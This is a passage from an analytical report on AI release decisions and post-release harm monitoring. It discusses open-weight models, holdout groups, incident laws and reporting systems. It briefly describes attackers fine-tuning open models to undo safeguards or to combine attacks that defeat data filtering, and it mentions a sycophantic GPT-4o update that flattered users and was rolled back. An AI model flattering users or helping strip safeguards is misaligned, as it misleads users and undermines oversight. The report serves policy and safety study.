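OpenAI created the dangerous version of gpt-oss itself, in a place where it could still delete the result. This was a far better basis for the release decision than a few weeks without incident among friendly users would have been. The comparison with other open models may have exaggerated what gpt-oss added, because the team did not give those models the same extra training.

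But the test measured what people could do with gpt-oss in the summer of 2025, and the copies will exist for much longer. Attackers can connect an old model to new software, or train it with methods invented after OpenAI ran its tests. If in 2028 they find a way to make it more dangerous, OpenAI cannot respond by changing the model. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although it brought in outside testers.

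### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Another option is to make the model less useful to attackers from the start. O'Brien and colleagues did this with several 6.9-billion-parameter models. Before training, they filtered out documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

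The filtered models contained much less knowledge of the dangerous topics, and that knowledge was hard to add afterwards. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. People had been able to undo earlier safeguards, which developers added to finished models, with a few hundred steps or fewer.

Attackers might not need to teach the model anything, though, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied, for instance through a search tool. Another safeguard helped, but none of the defences worked when the researchers combined the two attacks. The models were also small, and the tests covered knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself.

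OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in the model's training data, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without that cut. The two results are compatible, because a model can learn a subject from half the usual number of documents but will struggle if nearly all of them are missing.

Filtering training data suits some dangers better than others. Few users need to know in detail how to make a virus more infectious, but the skills needed to attack software overlap heavily with those needed to write and repair it. The developer also has to decide what to leave out before training, long before a limited rollout could reveal which knowledge people misuse.

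### An API stage before the weights

Mistral, a French AI company, recently released a model in both forms. Mistral's *Changelog* shows that it put Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, into public preview on 6 October 2026 and promised that the weights would follow soon. During the preview, customers could use the model only through Mistral's API. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models from China* reports that the company also planned to let cybersecurity experts and government authorities test a version with fewer restrictions. Mistral published the weights on 29 October, 23 days after the preview began.

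While a model is available only through an API, the developer can see how people use it, ban accounts, add filters and quickly replace the model. It can do none of this for copies that run on other people's computers. *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), a Russian news report, describes Mistral's warning that the safeguards on its API do not automatically carry over to such copies. Anyone who runs the model has to add their own, which an attacker will not do.

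The preview seems to have improved the product. Early testers wanted more control over how long the model spends on a problem, and Mistral added settings for this. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that Mistral trained the model for three more weeks. Its score on a test of programming work rose from 28% to 41%.

That improvement weakens the preview as a safety test, because the model Mistral published was noticeably more capable than the one customers had been using. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* quoted the company during the preview as saying that training was "still in flight". Evidence about the October preview is partly relevant to the final model, but a developer that wanted to learn as much as possible from an API stage would stop training first.

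Even if the API serves the same version of the model that is later released, the developer cannot learn from an API stage what people will do with the weights. Attackers who know the developer is watching have reason to wait until they can run the model in private, and the API's filters block some of the misuse that would otherwise reveal a problem. The reversible release in the two-period example was worth 13 units because the developer learned from it whether the irreversible one was safe. The developer may learn very little about misuse from an API stage, so most of the evidence has to come from tests of altered models.

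Mistral says that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests, the highest rate among open models. As Wallace and colleagues argued, a refusal rate applies only to the unaltered model. Outside experts' tests were potentially more informative because they covered a less restricted version. Mistral has acknowledged that the model could make real attacks easier, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

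Mistral still had reasons to publish its model. Software defenders often have to exploit a flaw to prove it is real, and closed models may refuse to help. Mistral says its model solved 93% of the exercises in one hacking benchmark, where GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored close to zero because they refused parts of the work.

Mistral's customers may also see irreversibility as an advantage. In June 2026 the United States temporarily restricted the distribution of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave companies elsewhere a reason to want a model that nobody could take away. Mistral's Pierre Stock said in CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* that "it's impossible to contain access" once the weights are out. He was describing a protection for users, but it also keeps attackers from losing access.

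### How much time does withholding buy?

A developer can keep its own weights private, but it cannot stop others from releasing similar models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has estimated that the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. Earlier estimates, cited by O'Brien and colleagues, put the gap at six to twelve months. If four months is right, a company that withholds the world's most capable model delays public access to similar abilities by about that long, while withholding a model no better than existing open ones causes no delay.

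Four months helps software companies that repair flaws quickly, but it is much too short to develop and distribute most vaccines. It is also a short time for observing slow harms. If an effect builds up along the exponential curve with a τ of one year, 28% of it appears in the first four months.

Waiting can lose all its value if someone else is about to publish. Suppose in the two-period example a competitor will release an equally dangerous model at the start of the second period, whatever the first developer does. The first developer may learn by then that such models are dangerous, but it can no longer prevent the harm by keeping its own weights private. That knowledge is useful only if it changes the competitor's mind or helps people defend themselves.

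The four-month figure is an average across general abilities, so the gap in a particular field, such as designing viruses, could be much longer or shorter. It also reflects what developers of open models have chosen to release so far. If they all withheld models above some level of danger, the gap would grow.

It would probably not grow forever, because training gets cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite GPT-3, which by one estimate cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. At that pace, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years, and many more organisations could afford it. Bernardi and colleagues therefore argue that societies should do more to adapt to dangerous abilities, for example by improving their defences, and rely less on keeping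 those abilities from spreading.

### The dispute over marginal risk

Publishing another model may do no harm if similar ones are already available. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should estimate marginal risk, which is the risk an open model adds beyond that from closed models, search engines and other existing tools. They reviewed research on several kinds of misuse, including phishing and biological weapons, and concluded that most of it could not establish the marginal risk. For example, a study might show that a model gives dangerous information but not check whether the same information is easy to find online.

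Supporters of open models also point out that publishing a model spreads power beyond a few companies, helps small firms compete, and lets outsiders examine the model closely. Some research on harms depends on published models. For example, Angell and colleagues' method for estimating the probability of very rare answers requires a model's weights.

In some cases the added harm is fairly clear. Bernardi and colleagues cite reports of people using open models to make sexual images of children, and of real people without their consent. A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can block such requests and ban the people who make them, but nobody can do this for a copy on a private computer.

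The evidence on biological weapons is much thinner. Hong and colleagues compared novices with and without AI, as Kapoor and colleagues ask researchers to do, but their trial was too small to settle whether AI helped. People will read this uncertainty as a reason to wait if they think developers must prove that a release is safe, or as a reason to publish if they think critics must prove that it is dangerous.

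Marginal risk also depends on the starting point. Suppose ten developers publish models one after another, and each model makes a certain kind of attack 10% more likely to succeed than the model before. Each developer can truthfully say that it added little, but after the tenth release, attacks are 2.6 times as likely to succeed as before the first. OpenAI gave more weight to comparisons with already available models for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases, partly because it would have no meaningful way to intervene after publication. The next developer can now include gpt-oss in that comparison.

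A company deciding whether to release one model still has good reason to use marginal risk. If an equally capable open model exists, holding back the new one denies people its benefits and barely inconveniences an attacker. This argument fails for the first model to cross a dangerous threshold, because attackers have no comparable alternative. Governments should also measure risk from a fixed date, since they are responsible for the total risk and could ask all ten developers to stop.

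### When users want a model back

A company can technically switch off a closed model at any time. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu. Many users objected immediately. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others wrote that they had lost a friend. Within about a day, Sam Altman promised to restore it for paying subscribers. He later said that suddenly removing models that people relied on for their work had been a mistake.

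OpenAI kept GPT-4o for another six months and retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could be several hundred thousand people, and some of them protested again.

The April 2025 rollback had been much easier, because the update was only days old and users already knew the version that replaced it. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August, people had been using it for 15 months. OpenAI restored it partly for commercial reasons, since the people who complained included paying customers, but sudden withdrawal could also hurt someone who depended on the model for company.

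A chatbot that makes people dependent is therefore harder to withdraw the longer it has been available. The users who object most strongly may include those it has harmed most. Their protests do not show that the model was good for them, just as heavy use of Facebook did not show that Facebook was good for its users. But a company that ignored these protests would be overruling adults about their own lives on evidence that is still weak.

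OpenAI gave users about two weeks' notice of the retirement in February, after giving them none in August. Notice lets people save their conversations and get used to a replacement. It also means a company may keep offering a model during the notice period after deciding that the model is bad for people.

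## Finding these harms after release

The longer people depend on a chatbot, the harder it is to withdraw, so a harm missed in a limited rollout should be found as soon as possible after general release. Drug regulators call the search for such harms post-market surveillance, the systematic collection of evidence after a product goes on sale. AI gets much less of it than drugs do. Williams and Scurrell cite research in which only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for such surveillance, and medicine has stricter rules than most fields.

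### Keeping some people on the old version

A holdout group is a randomly chosen group of users from whom a developer withholds a new feature after everyone else has it. The developer has to be able to switch the feature off for individuals, measure the same outcome in both groups, and keep the groups unchanged for a year or more. Because the groups are chosen at random, a gap between them that widens over that time is good evidence of a slow effect.

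A holdout group can reveal harms that come from a person's own use. If the feature also hurts people who don't use it, the holdout group suffers too, so comparing the groups misses that part of the harm. People in the holdout group may also get a similar feature from another company. Old versions also have their own faults. If OpenAI had kept a holdout group on GPT-4o after launching GPT-5, those people would have kept using the more sycophantic model.

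Keeping a holdout group on an old version can lead to deaths that the new version would have prevented. Suppose a new version of a chatbot either prevents or causes one suicide a year among every 100,000 users, and the suicide rate is otherwise 14 per 100,000, roughly the American figure. By the same approximation as for other rare harms, the developer would need about 11 million user-years in the holdout group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if it could count every suicide. If the new version prevents suicides, about 110 people in the holdout group will die whom it would have saved. If it causes them, being in the group will save about 110 people. The number is the same whether 11 million people wait for one year or 5.5 million wait for two.

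Companies usually release a version because they think it is better, so they expect the holdout group to miss out. A developer who had no idea whether the version was better or worse would lose nothing, on average, by holding people back. In a service with 500 million users, delaying the release for everyone by a year would withhold 500 million user-years of whatever the version offers, about 45 times as much as a holdout group of 11 million gives up. But the holdout group leaves the other 489 million people exposed, so it suits modest, reversible harms better than catastrophic ones.

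### One region at a time

Researchers need to compare whole communities to find a harm that passes between people. They could do this with Facebook because it reached colleges in batches. A developer could create similar conditions by releasing a product to regions in random order, months apart. Researchers would survey everyone in each region, including people who never use the product, and compare the change in regions that have it with the change in regions that don't have it yet.

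The random order matters because companies otherwise start with unusual places. Some, for example, have launched AI features later in the European Union because of its laws, but Europe and America differ in too many other ways for one such comparison to show much about the features' effects.

The number of regions limits precision much more than the number of people. Suppose average wellbeing in a region typically drifts by 0.05 standard deviations between surveys for reasons unrelated to AI. With ten regions that have the product and ten that don't, researchers could reliably detect effects no smaller than about 0.06 standard deviations, however many people they surveyed. To detect an effect of 0.02, they would need about 100 regions of each kind.

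Regions are also hard to keep separate. People in a region still waiting for the release can reach the website, and they can receive a student essay or job application written with AI elsewhere. The gaps between regional releases also have to be long, because if a harm builds up with a τ of one year, only 39% of it appears in six months. Few companies would willingly leave a market to competitors for that long.

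Regions that get an AI system last escape a harm if the developer finds it before the release reaches them. They also have time to prepare, which is one reason Bernardi and colleagues want AI companies to release their most advanced systems in stages.

### Health registers and long-running surveys

Neither design reveals who became ill. In countries such as Denmark, national health registers cover almost the whole population. If users agreed, researchers could link these registers to records of chatbot use and count diagnoses among users and non-users for years.

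Detecting a 20% increase in psychosis takes about 1.7 million user-years per group. If a million people in such a country used chatbots heavily and another million never did, the registers would provide that much data in under two years. But people at elevated risk of psychosis tend to use chatbots more often, as Buck and Maheux found among young adults, so heavy users would probably have more diagnoses even if chatbots were harmless. If chatbots were released in some regions before others, researchers could avoid much of this problem by using the registers to compare everyone in the early regions with everyone in the late ones.

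Diagnoses take time, and some are never made. Vadlamani and colleagues count missing and delayed outcomes among the main difficulties in auditing AI after release. They suggest treating an audit as a running estimate, with explicit uncertainty, of the risk that a system is breaking a stated limit, rather than as a single pass or fail.

Registers also record only harms that lead someone to see a doctor. To learn about friendships or skills, researchers have to question or test people. A cohort study does this by returning to the same people year after year, whether or not they use AI. It has to start before most of them use the product, and researchers have to guess which questions will matter. A study of students that started now might struggle to find any who had never used a chatbot. The people a chatbot has isolated may also be the first to drop out.

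### Searching conversations

Developers can look for signs of harm much sooner by analyzing what people write to a chatbot. Anthropic's system for this, Clio, groups similar conversations in a batch of transcripts and has Claude name each group, as Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. The aim is to discover uses that nobody thought to look for.

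Analysts read descriptions of groups instead of individual transcripts. Clio also drops very small groups, because a description of a few people might identify them. A harm that affects only forty people could therefore be missing from the results. The transcripts contain nothing about people who don't use Claude, and they rarely show what users did next. Outsiders cannot check the results, since they can usually only send messages to a commercial model and read its answers.

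A developer that already knows which messages to look for can train a detector, but false alarms are a serious problem when those messages are rare. Suppose 0.01% of messages are of concern, and a detector catches 90% of these (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99.9% of the rest (its specificity). The table shows the results for a million messages.

| Messages | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
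| 100 of concern | 90 | 10 |
| 999,900 others | 1,000 | 998,900 |

Only 90 of the 1,090 alerts are correct, or about 8%. A service that handles a billion messages a day would get more than a million alerts a day. That may be acceptable if an alert only makes the chatbot show a helpline number, but it would be terrible if the company called the police each time. Requiring a second detector with the same accuracy and unrelated errors to agree would reduce the alerts to 81 real cases and one false one. In practice, both detectors would probably flag some of the same innocent messages, such as a novelist's draft of a suicide note.

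False alarms also make it hard to follow a trend. If the share of messages of concern doubled, alerts per million would rise only from 1,090 to 1,180. A drop in specificity from 99.9% to 99.89% would have almost the same effect. The developer could distinguish the two causes by having people read a random sample of 1,000 alerts. The reviewers should find about 83 real cases normally, about 150 if the share has doubled, and about 76 if specificity has dropped.

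### How drug regulators find a signal

Drug regulators also have to find a few meaningful reports among many irrelevant ones. Doctors, patients and companies report illnesses that followed treatment, and the drug did not cause most of them. So regulators look for an illness that makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug.

| | Reports of bowel blockage | Other reports | Total |
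|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Bowel blockage accounts for 2% of reports about the new drug and 0.5% of reports about the others. The proportional reporting ratio is the first figure divided by the second, which is 4. Under a rule Evans, Waller and Davis proposed in 2001, this counts as a signal if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and the chi-squared value, from a standard statistical test, is at least 4. Here the chi-squared value is about 43. A signal is a reason to investigate, as the early reports about RotaShield were, but it does not prove that the drug caused the harm.

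The calculation works even if nobody knows how many people took the drug, which makes it practical but also easy to distort. If a newspaper story prompted another 1,000 people to report headaches from the new drug, the ratio for bowel blockage would fall to 2, even though nobody's risk had changed.

A regulator could compare chatbots in the same way, for example by checking whether delusions make up a larger share of complaints about one chatbot than about the others. But if every chatbot fed delusions equally, every ratio would be about 1 and no signal would appear.

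To estimate the actual risk, the regulator would also need to know how much people use each model. Health authorities know roughly how many doses of a vaccine doctors have given, but AI companies rarely publish how many hours people spend with each model. Stanford University's AI Index counted 149 documented AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Williams and Scurrell read the rise as a sign that safety work is falling behind deployment. The count could also have risen because people used AI more, or because journalists covered it more closely.

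A vaccine stays the same from year to year and has a batch number on its packaging, but a chatbot can change every few weeks, and someone who complains about it may not know which version they used. American health workers must report certain illnesses that follow vaccination, but a psychiatrist whose patient has delusions generally has no duty to ask whether a chatbot was involved or to report it if one was.

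### Reports from the public

Dai and colleagues propose a reporting system for AI that would catch some of the harms that limited rollouts miss. Anyone affected by a particular AI system, possibly including a user's relatives, could describe a bad experience. The organisation running the reporting system would look for patterns over time and act when the reports met certain conditions. For example, hundreds of similar reports might justify a rollback, even though a single report of an odd reply proves little.

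Dai and colleagues argue that collecting complaints achieves much less if nobody looks for patterns in them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to respond. Academics have found troubling patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that resulted. American vaccine regulators, by contrast, look for patterns across the reports they receive. During COVID-19 vaccination, doctors noticed individual cases of myocarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle. Later analysis that included these reports showed that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues think that an analysis by age and sex could have confirmed this sooner.

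Dai and colleagues describe the withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update as an accidental success of the same kind. Likes and reposts on X showed OpenAI how many people had the same complaint. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed "spiritual delusions" during weeks of chatbot use. This harm was worse, but coverage in national magazines did not lead to a rollback. Dai and colleagues suspect that the Reddit threads and magazine features were less persuasive because they presented individual stories. They acknowledge that the problem was also harder to fix.

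A formal reporting system would depend less on whether a fault was funny enough to share, but it would still suit sudden faults best. A man who believes a chatbot has chosen him for a mission won't report it, though his wife might, possibly after several months. Many people never report anything. Organised groups could also submit false reports, as they already do with online reviews.

Checking the reports often also produces false alarms. If each weekly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the weeks are independent, a harmless product has a 93% chance of at least one in a year. Dai and colleagues developed a method for detecting discrimination that uses a sequential test, which requires stronger evidence so that repeated checks don't raise the overall risk of a false alarm above a chosen level.

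Whoever runs the reporting system has to be willing and able to act on the reports. A developer can change its product at once, but it can also ignore the reports or keep them secret. A hospital that uses AI to write up appointments cannot repair the software, but if it found that the notes gave the wrong times for taking medicines, it could warn its doctors and complain to the developer. Outside groups are freer to publish but have less secure funding. The Mozilla Foundation used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching, and found that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything as a result.

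### Complaints people have already posted

Researchers can also search for complaints that nobody submitted formally. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find posts about harm from AI among 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The model selected 575,000 posts, then sorted them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The most common category was ordinary frustration with a product, which applied to 45% of the selected posts. About 14% concerned psychological distress.

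Rowe and colleagues report that 70% of the posts the filter selected were about AI harms, and that it caught 97% of all such posts. The second figure is probably too high. They checked 50 selected posts and 50 rejected ones, and their results imply that one of the rejected posts was about a harm. But the filter rejected about nine times as many posts as it selected. If one in 50 of all the rejected posts was about a harm, the filter caught only about 80% of such posts and missed roughly 100,000. Because this estimate rests on a single error in the sample, the true figure could be well above or below 80%.

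Some harms showed up quickly on Reddit. Posts about grief for a lost AI companion jumped in August 2025, when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o, and again when it retired the model in February 2026. Rowe and colleagues say the effects were visible in their data within days. But they were looking back at events they already knew about. Someone watching live would have had to notice one jump among dozens of subcategories and judge whether it mattered.

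The method is much weaker for diffuse harms. More than 70% of the posts described harm to the person writing, and concerns such as the concentration of power were too rare to get their own category. A graduate who can't find work because companies are hiring fewer beginners has no specific AI product to complain about. Rowe and colleagues also warn that Reddit under-represents women, older people and those who don't speak English.

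### Separate baselines for each age group

An average over all users can hide a harm to one age group. Suppose every age group uses a chatbot for an average of 30 minutes a day, and teenagers make up 5% of users. If teenagers' use doubles to an hour and nobody else's changes, the overall average rises only to 31.5 minutes.

Williams and Scurrell would therefore compare people with others at the same stage of life, from early childhood to old age. Longer sessions might be healthy for an adult but a sign of dependency in a 14-year-old. Outside evaluators would track measures such as how long people take to stop a conversation, how much they talk to AI compared with other people, and how well they do a task without help. They would watch people over 65 especially closely, because people that age often control their own savings and medical care but may find it harder to judge whether an AI is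 trustworthy.

Williams and Scurrell acknowledge that nobody has validated these measures yet. It would also be difficult to separate the effects of AI from everything else in people's lives, or the effects of age from those of generation. If 70-year-olds trust chatbots more than 40-year-olds do, the cause may be ageing or having grown up without computers. If teenagers are 5% of users, a developer needs 20 times as many users overall to study teenagers as precisely as it could study everyone together. It also has to know its users' ages, which many would rather not reveal.

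### What counts as an incident in law

Collecting more data doesn't help if people disagree about what would count as harm. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants in American courts will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that its false alarms disproportionately affected Black defendants. The developer, using the same data, replied that the program was fair by a different standard, under which a given score should mean the same risk for every group.

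Several laws now define which AI incidents companies have to report. In the EU AI Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU will require providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to monitor the systems throughout their lifetimes and report serious incidents. It has postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

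Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to track and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines, from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, explicitly including mental health. A psychotic episode could qualify if the developer had good reason to suspect that its model caused it. A gradual loss of skill or friends probably would not qualify, since no single case is serious enough and there is no distinct incident to report. The law does cover one kind of diffuse harm, because a hiring tool that breaks equality law counts even if no rejected applicant finds out.

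California's SB 53 is much narrower. Developers of the most powerful models must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. These include physical injuries that result from losing control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a chatbot contributed to 1,000 separate suicides, those deaths would not meet this definition. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's law closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report.

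Williams and Scurrell also want regulators to add up mild signals, as epidemiologists do, so that an accumulating harm can trigger action before it becomes a catastrophe. This is in tension with their plan for passing on findings, which would give one severe case more weight than many mild ones. A regulator would need both rules. It could also require companies to publish rates, such as the share of users in each age group who show signs of dependency on each model. OpenAI voluntarily published rough estimates of such rates in 2025, though without this breakdown. Regular figures would show slow changes that no incident report contains, and would provide part of the missing denominator.

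### Acting before the evidence is complete

Most of these methods only measure harm, so they don't help people unless someone acts on the results. The table shows which methods also protect people in the meantime.

| Method | Harms it suits best | Who escapes the harm during the study |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout group | Slow harms from a person's own use | The people held back |
| Release by region | Diffuse harms, and slow ones if the gaps are long | Regions still waiting |
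| Health registers and cohort studies | Rare or slow harms | Nobody |
| Analysis of conversations | Harms that show in what people write | Nobody, unless an alert brings help |
| Public reports and social media | Sudden, noticeable harms | Nobody |

A developer that releases a model's weights cannot keep a holdout group or read conversations on other people's computers. Health registers, surveys and public reports would still work, but the developer could not withdraw the model if they revealed a harm.

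Kolt does not expect companies to solve these problems unprompted, because diffuse harms fall mostly on others. He proposes five principles for regulators, which he calls "algorithmic preparedness". Regulators should anticipate harms to society as a whole and use a varied set of rules, so that one mistake does not make them all fail. The rules should keep working as AI spreads, which probably means using AI to enforce some of them, and regulators should test them by experiment. Finally, they should give extra weight to worst cases.

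One of Kolt's suggested experiments is a bounty for people who find faults in high-risk systems. Regulators would vary the reward at random and plant some faults to see who found them. Nobody can plant a ten-year loss of skill, but analysts could add invented cases of psychosis to a copy of a health register and see how many it took to trigger an alarm. If the monitoring missed a 50% increase, the lack of an alarm on the real data would offer little reassurance.

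Kolt rejects the strict precautionary principle, which would restrict a potentially hazardous technology until its safety was clear, because it doesn't account for the benefits lost by going without the technology. When nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, he is more sympathetic to choosing the policy with the least bad worst case. That rule is hard to apply if both choices could end terribly. For example, releasing a model that is good at biology might help someone start an epidemic, but withholding it might delay a vaccine that would stop one.

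Bernardi and colleagues favour adaptation, which means reducing the damage from an AI ability that people already have. Society can make harmful uses harder, block the harm when someone attempts it, or limit the consequences afterwards. Against AI-written phishing emails, for example, a company could hide its employees' contact details, train staff to spot fakes, and restrict what any one stolen password can open.

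Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, and checking whether it worked. The first step is difficult when harms are slow and diffuse. They point out that AI often contributes to harm far less directly than smoking does, and that society took decades to act on smoking even after people widely understood its effects. Fixing a chatbot's training depends on knowing the cause of a harm, but some other remedies don't. For example, help for unemployed graduates is useful whether they lost their jobs because of AI or high interest rates.

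Others are more relaxed and think there will be plenty of time. Electricity took decades to make factories much more productive, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work, and AI may spread just as slowly through hospitals and courts. People who think this would probably welcome cohort studies. They prefer making society more resilient and reducing uncertainty about AI's effects to imposing drastic restrictions, which they think could do more harm than good.

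Researchers may have more time to study some harms than others before many people are exposed. Adoption is slow where organisations have to change first, so there may be years to study the effects on medicine or law while few people are exposed. But people can confide in a chatbot without waiting for an organisation to change, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users less than three years after its launch.
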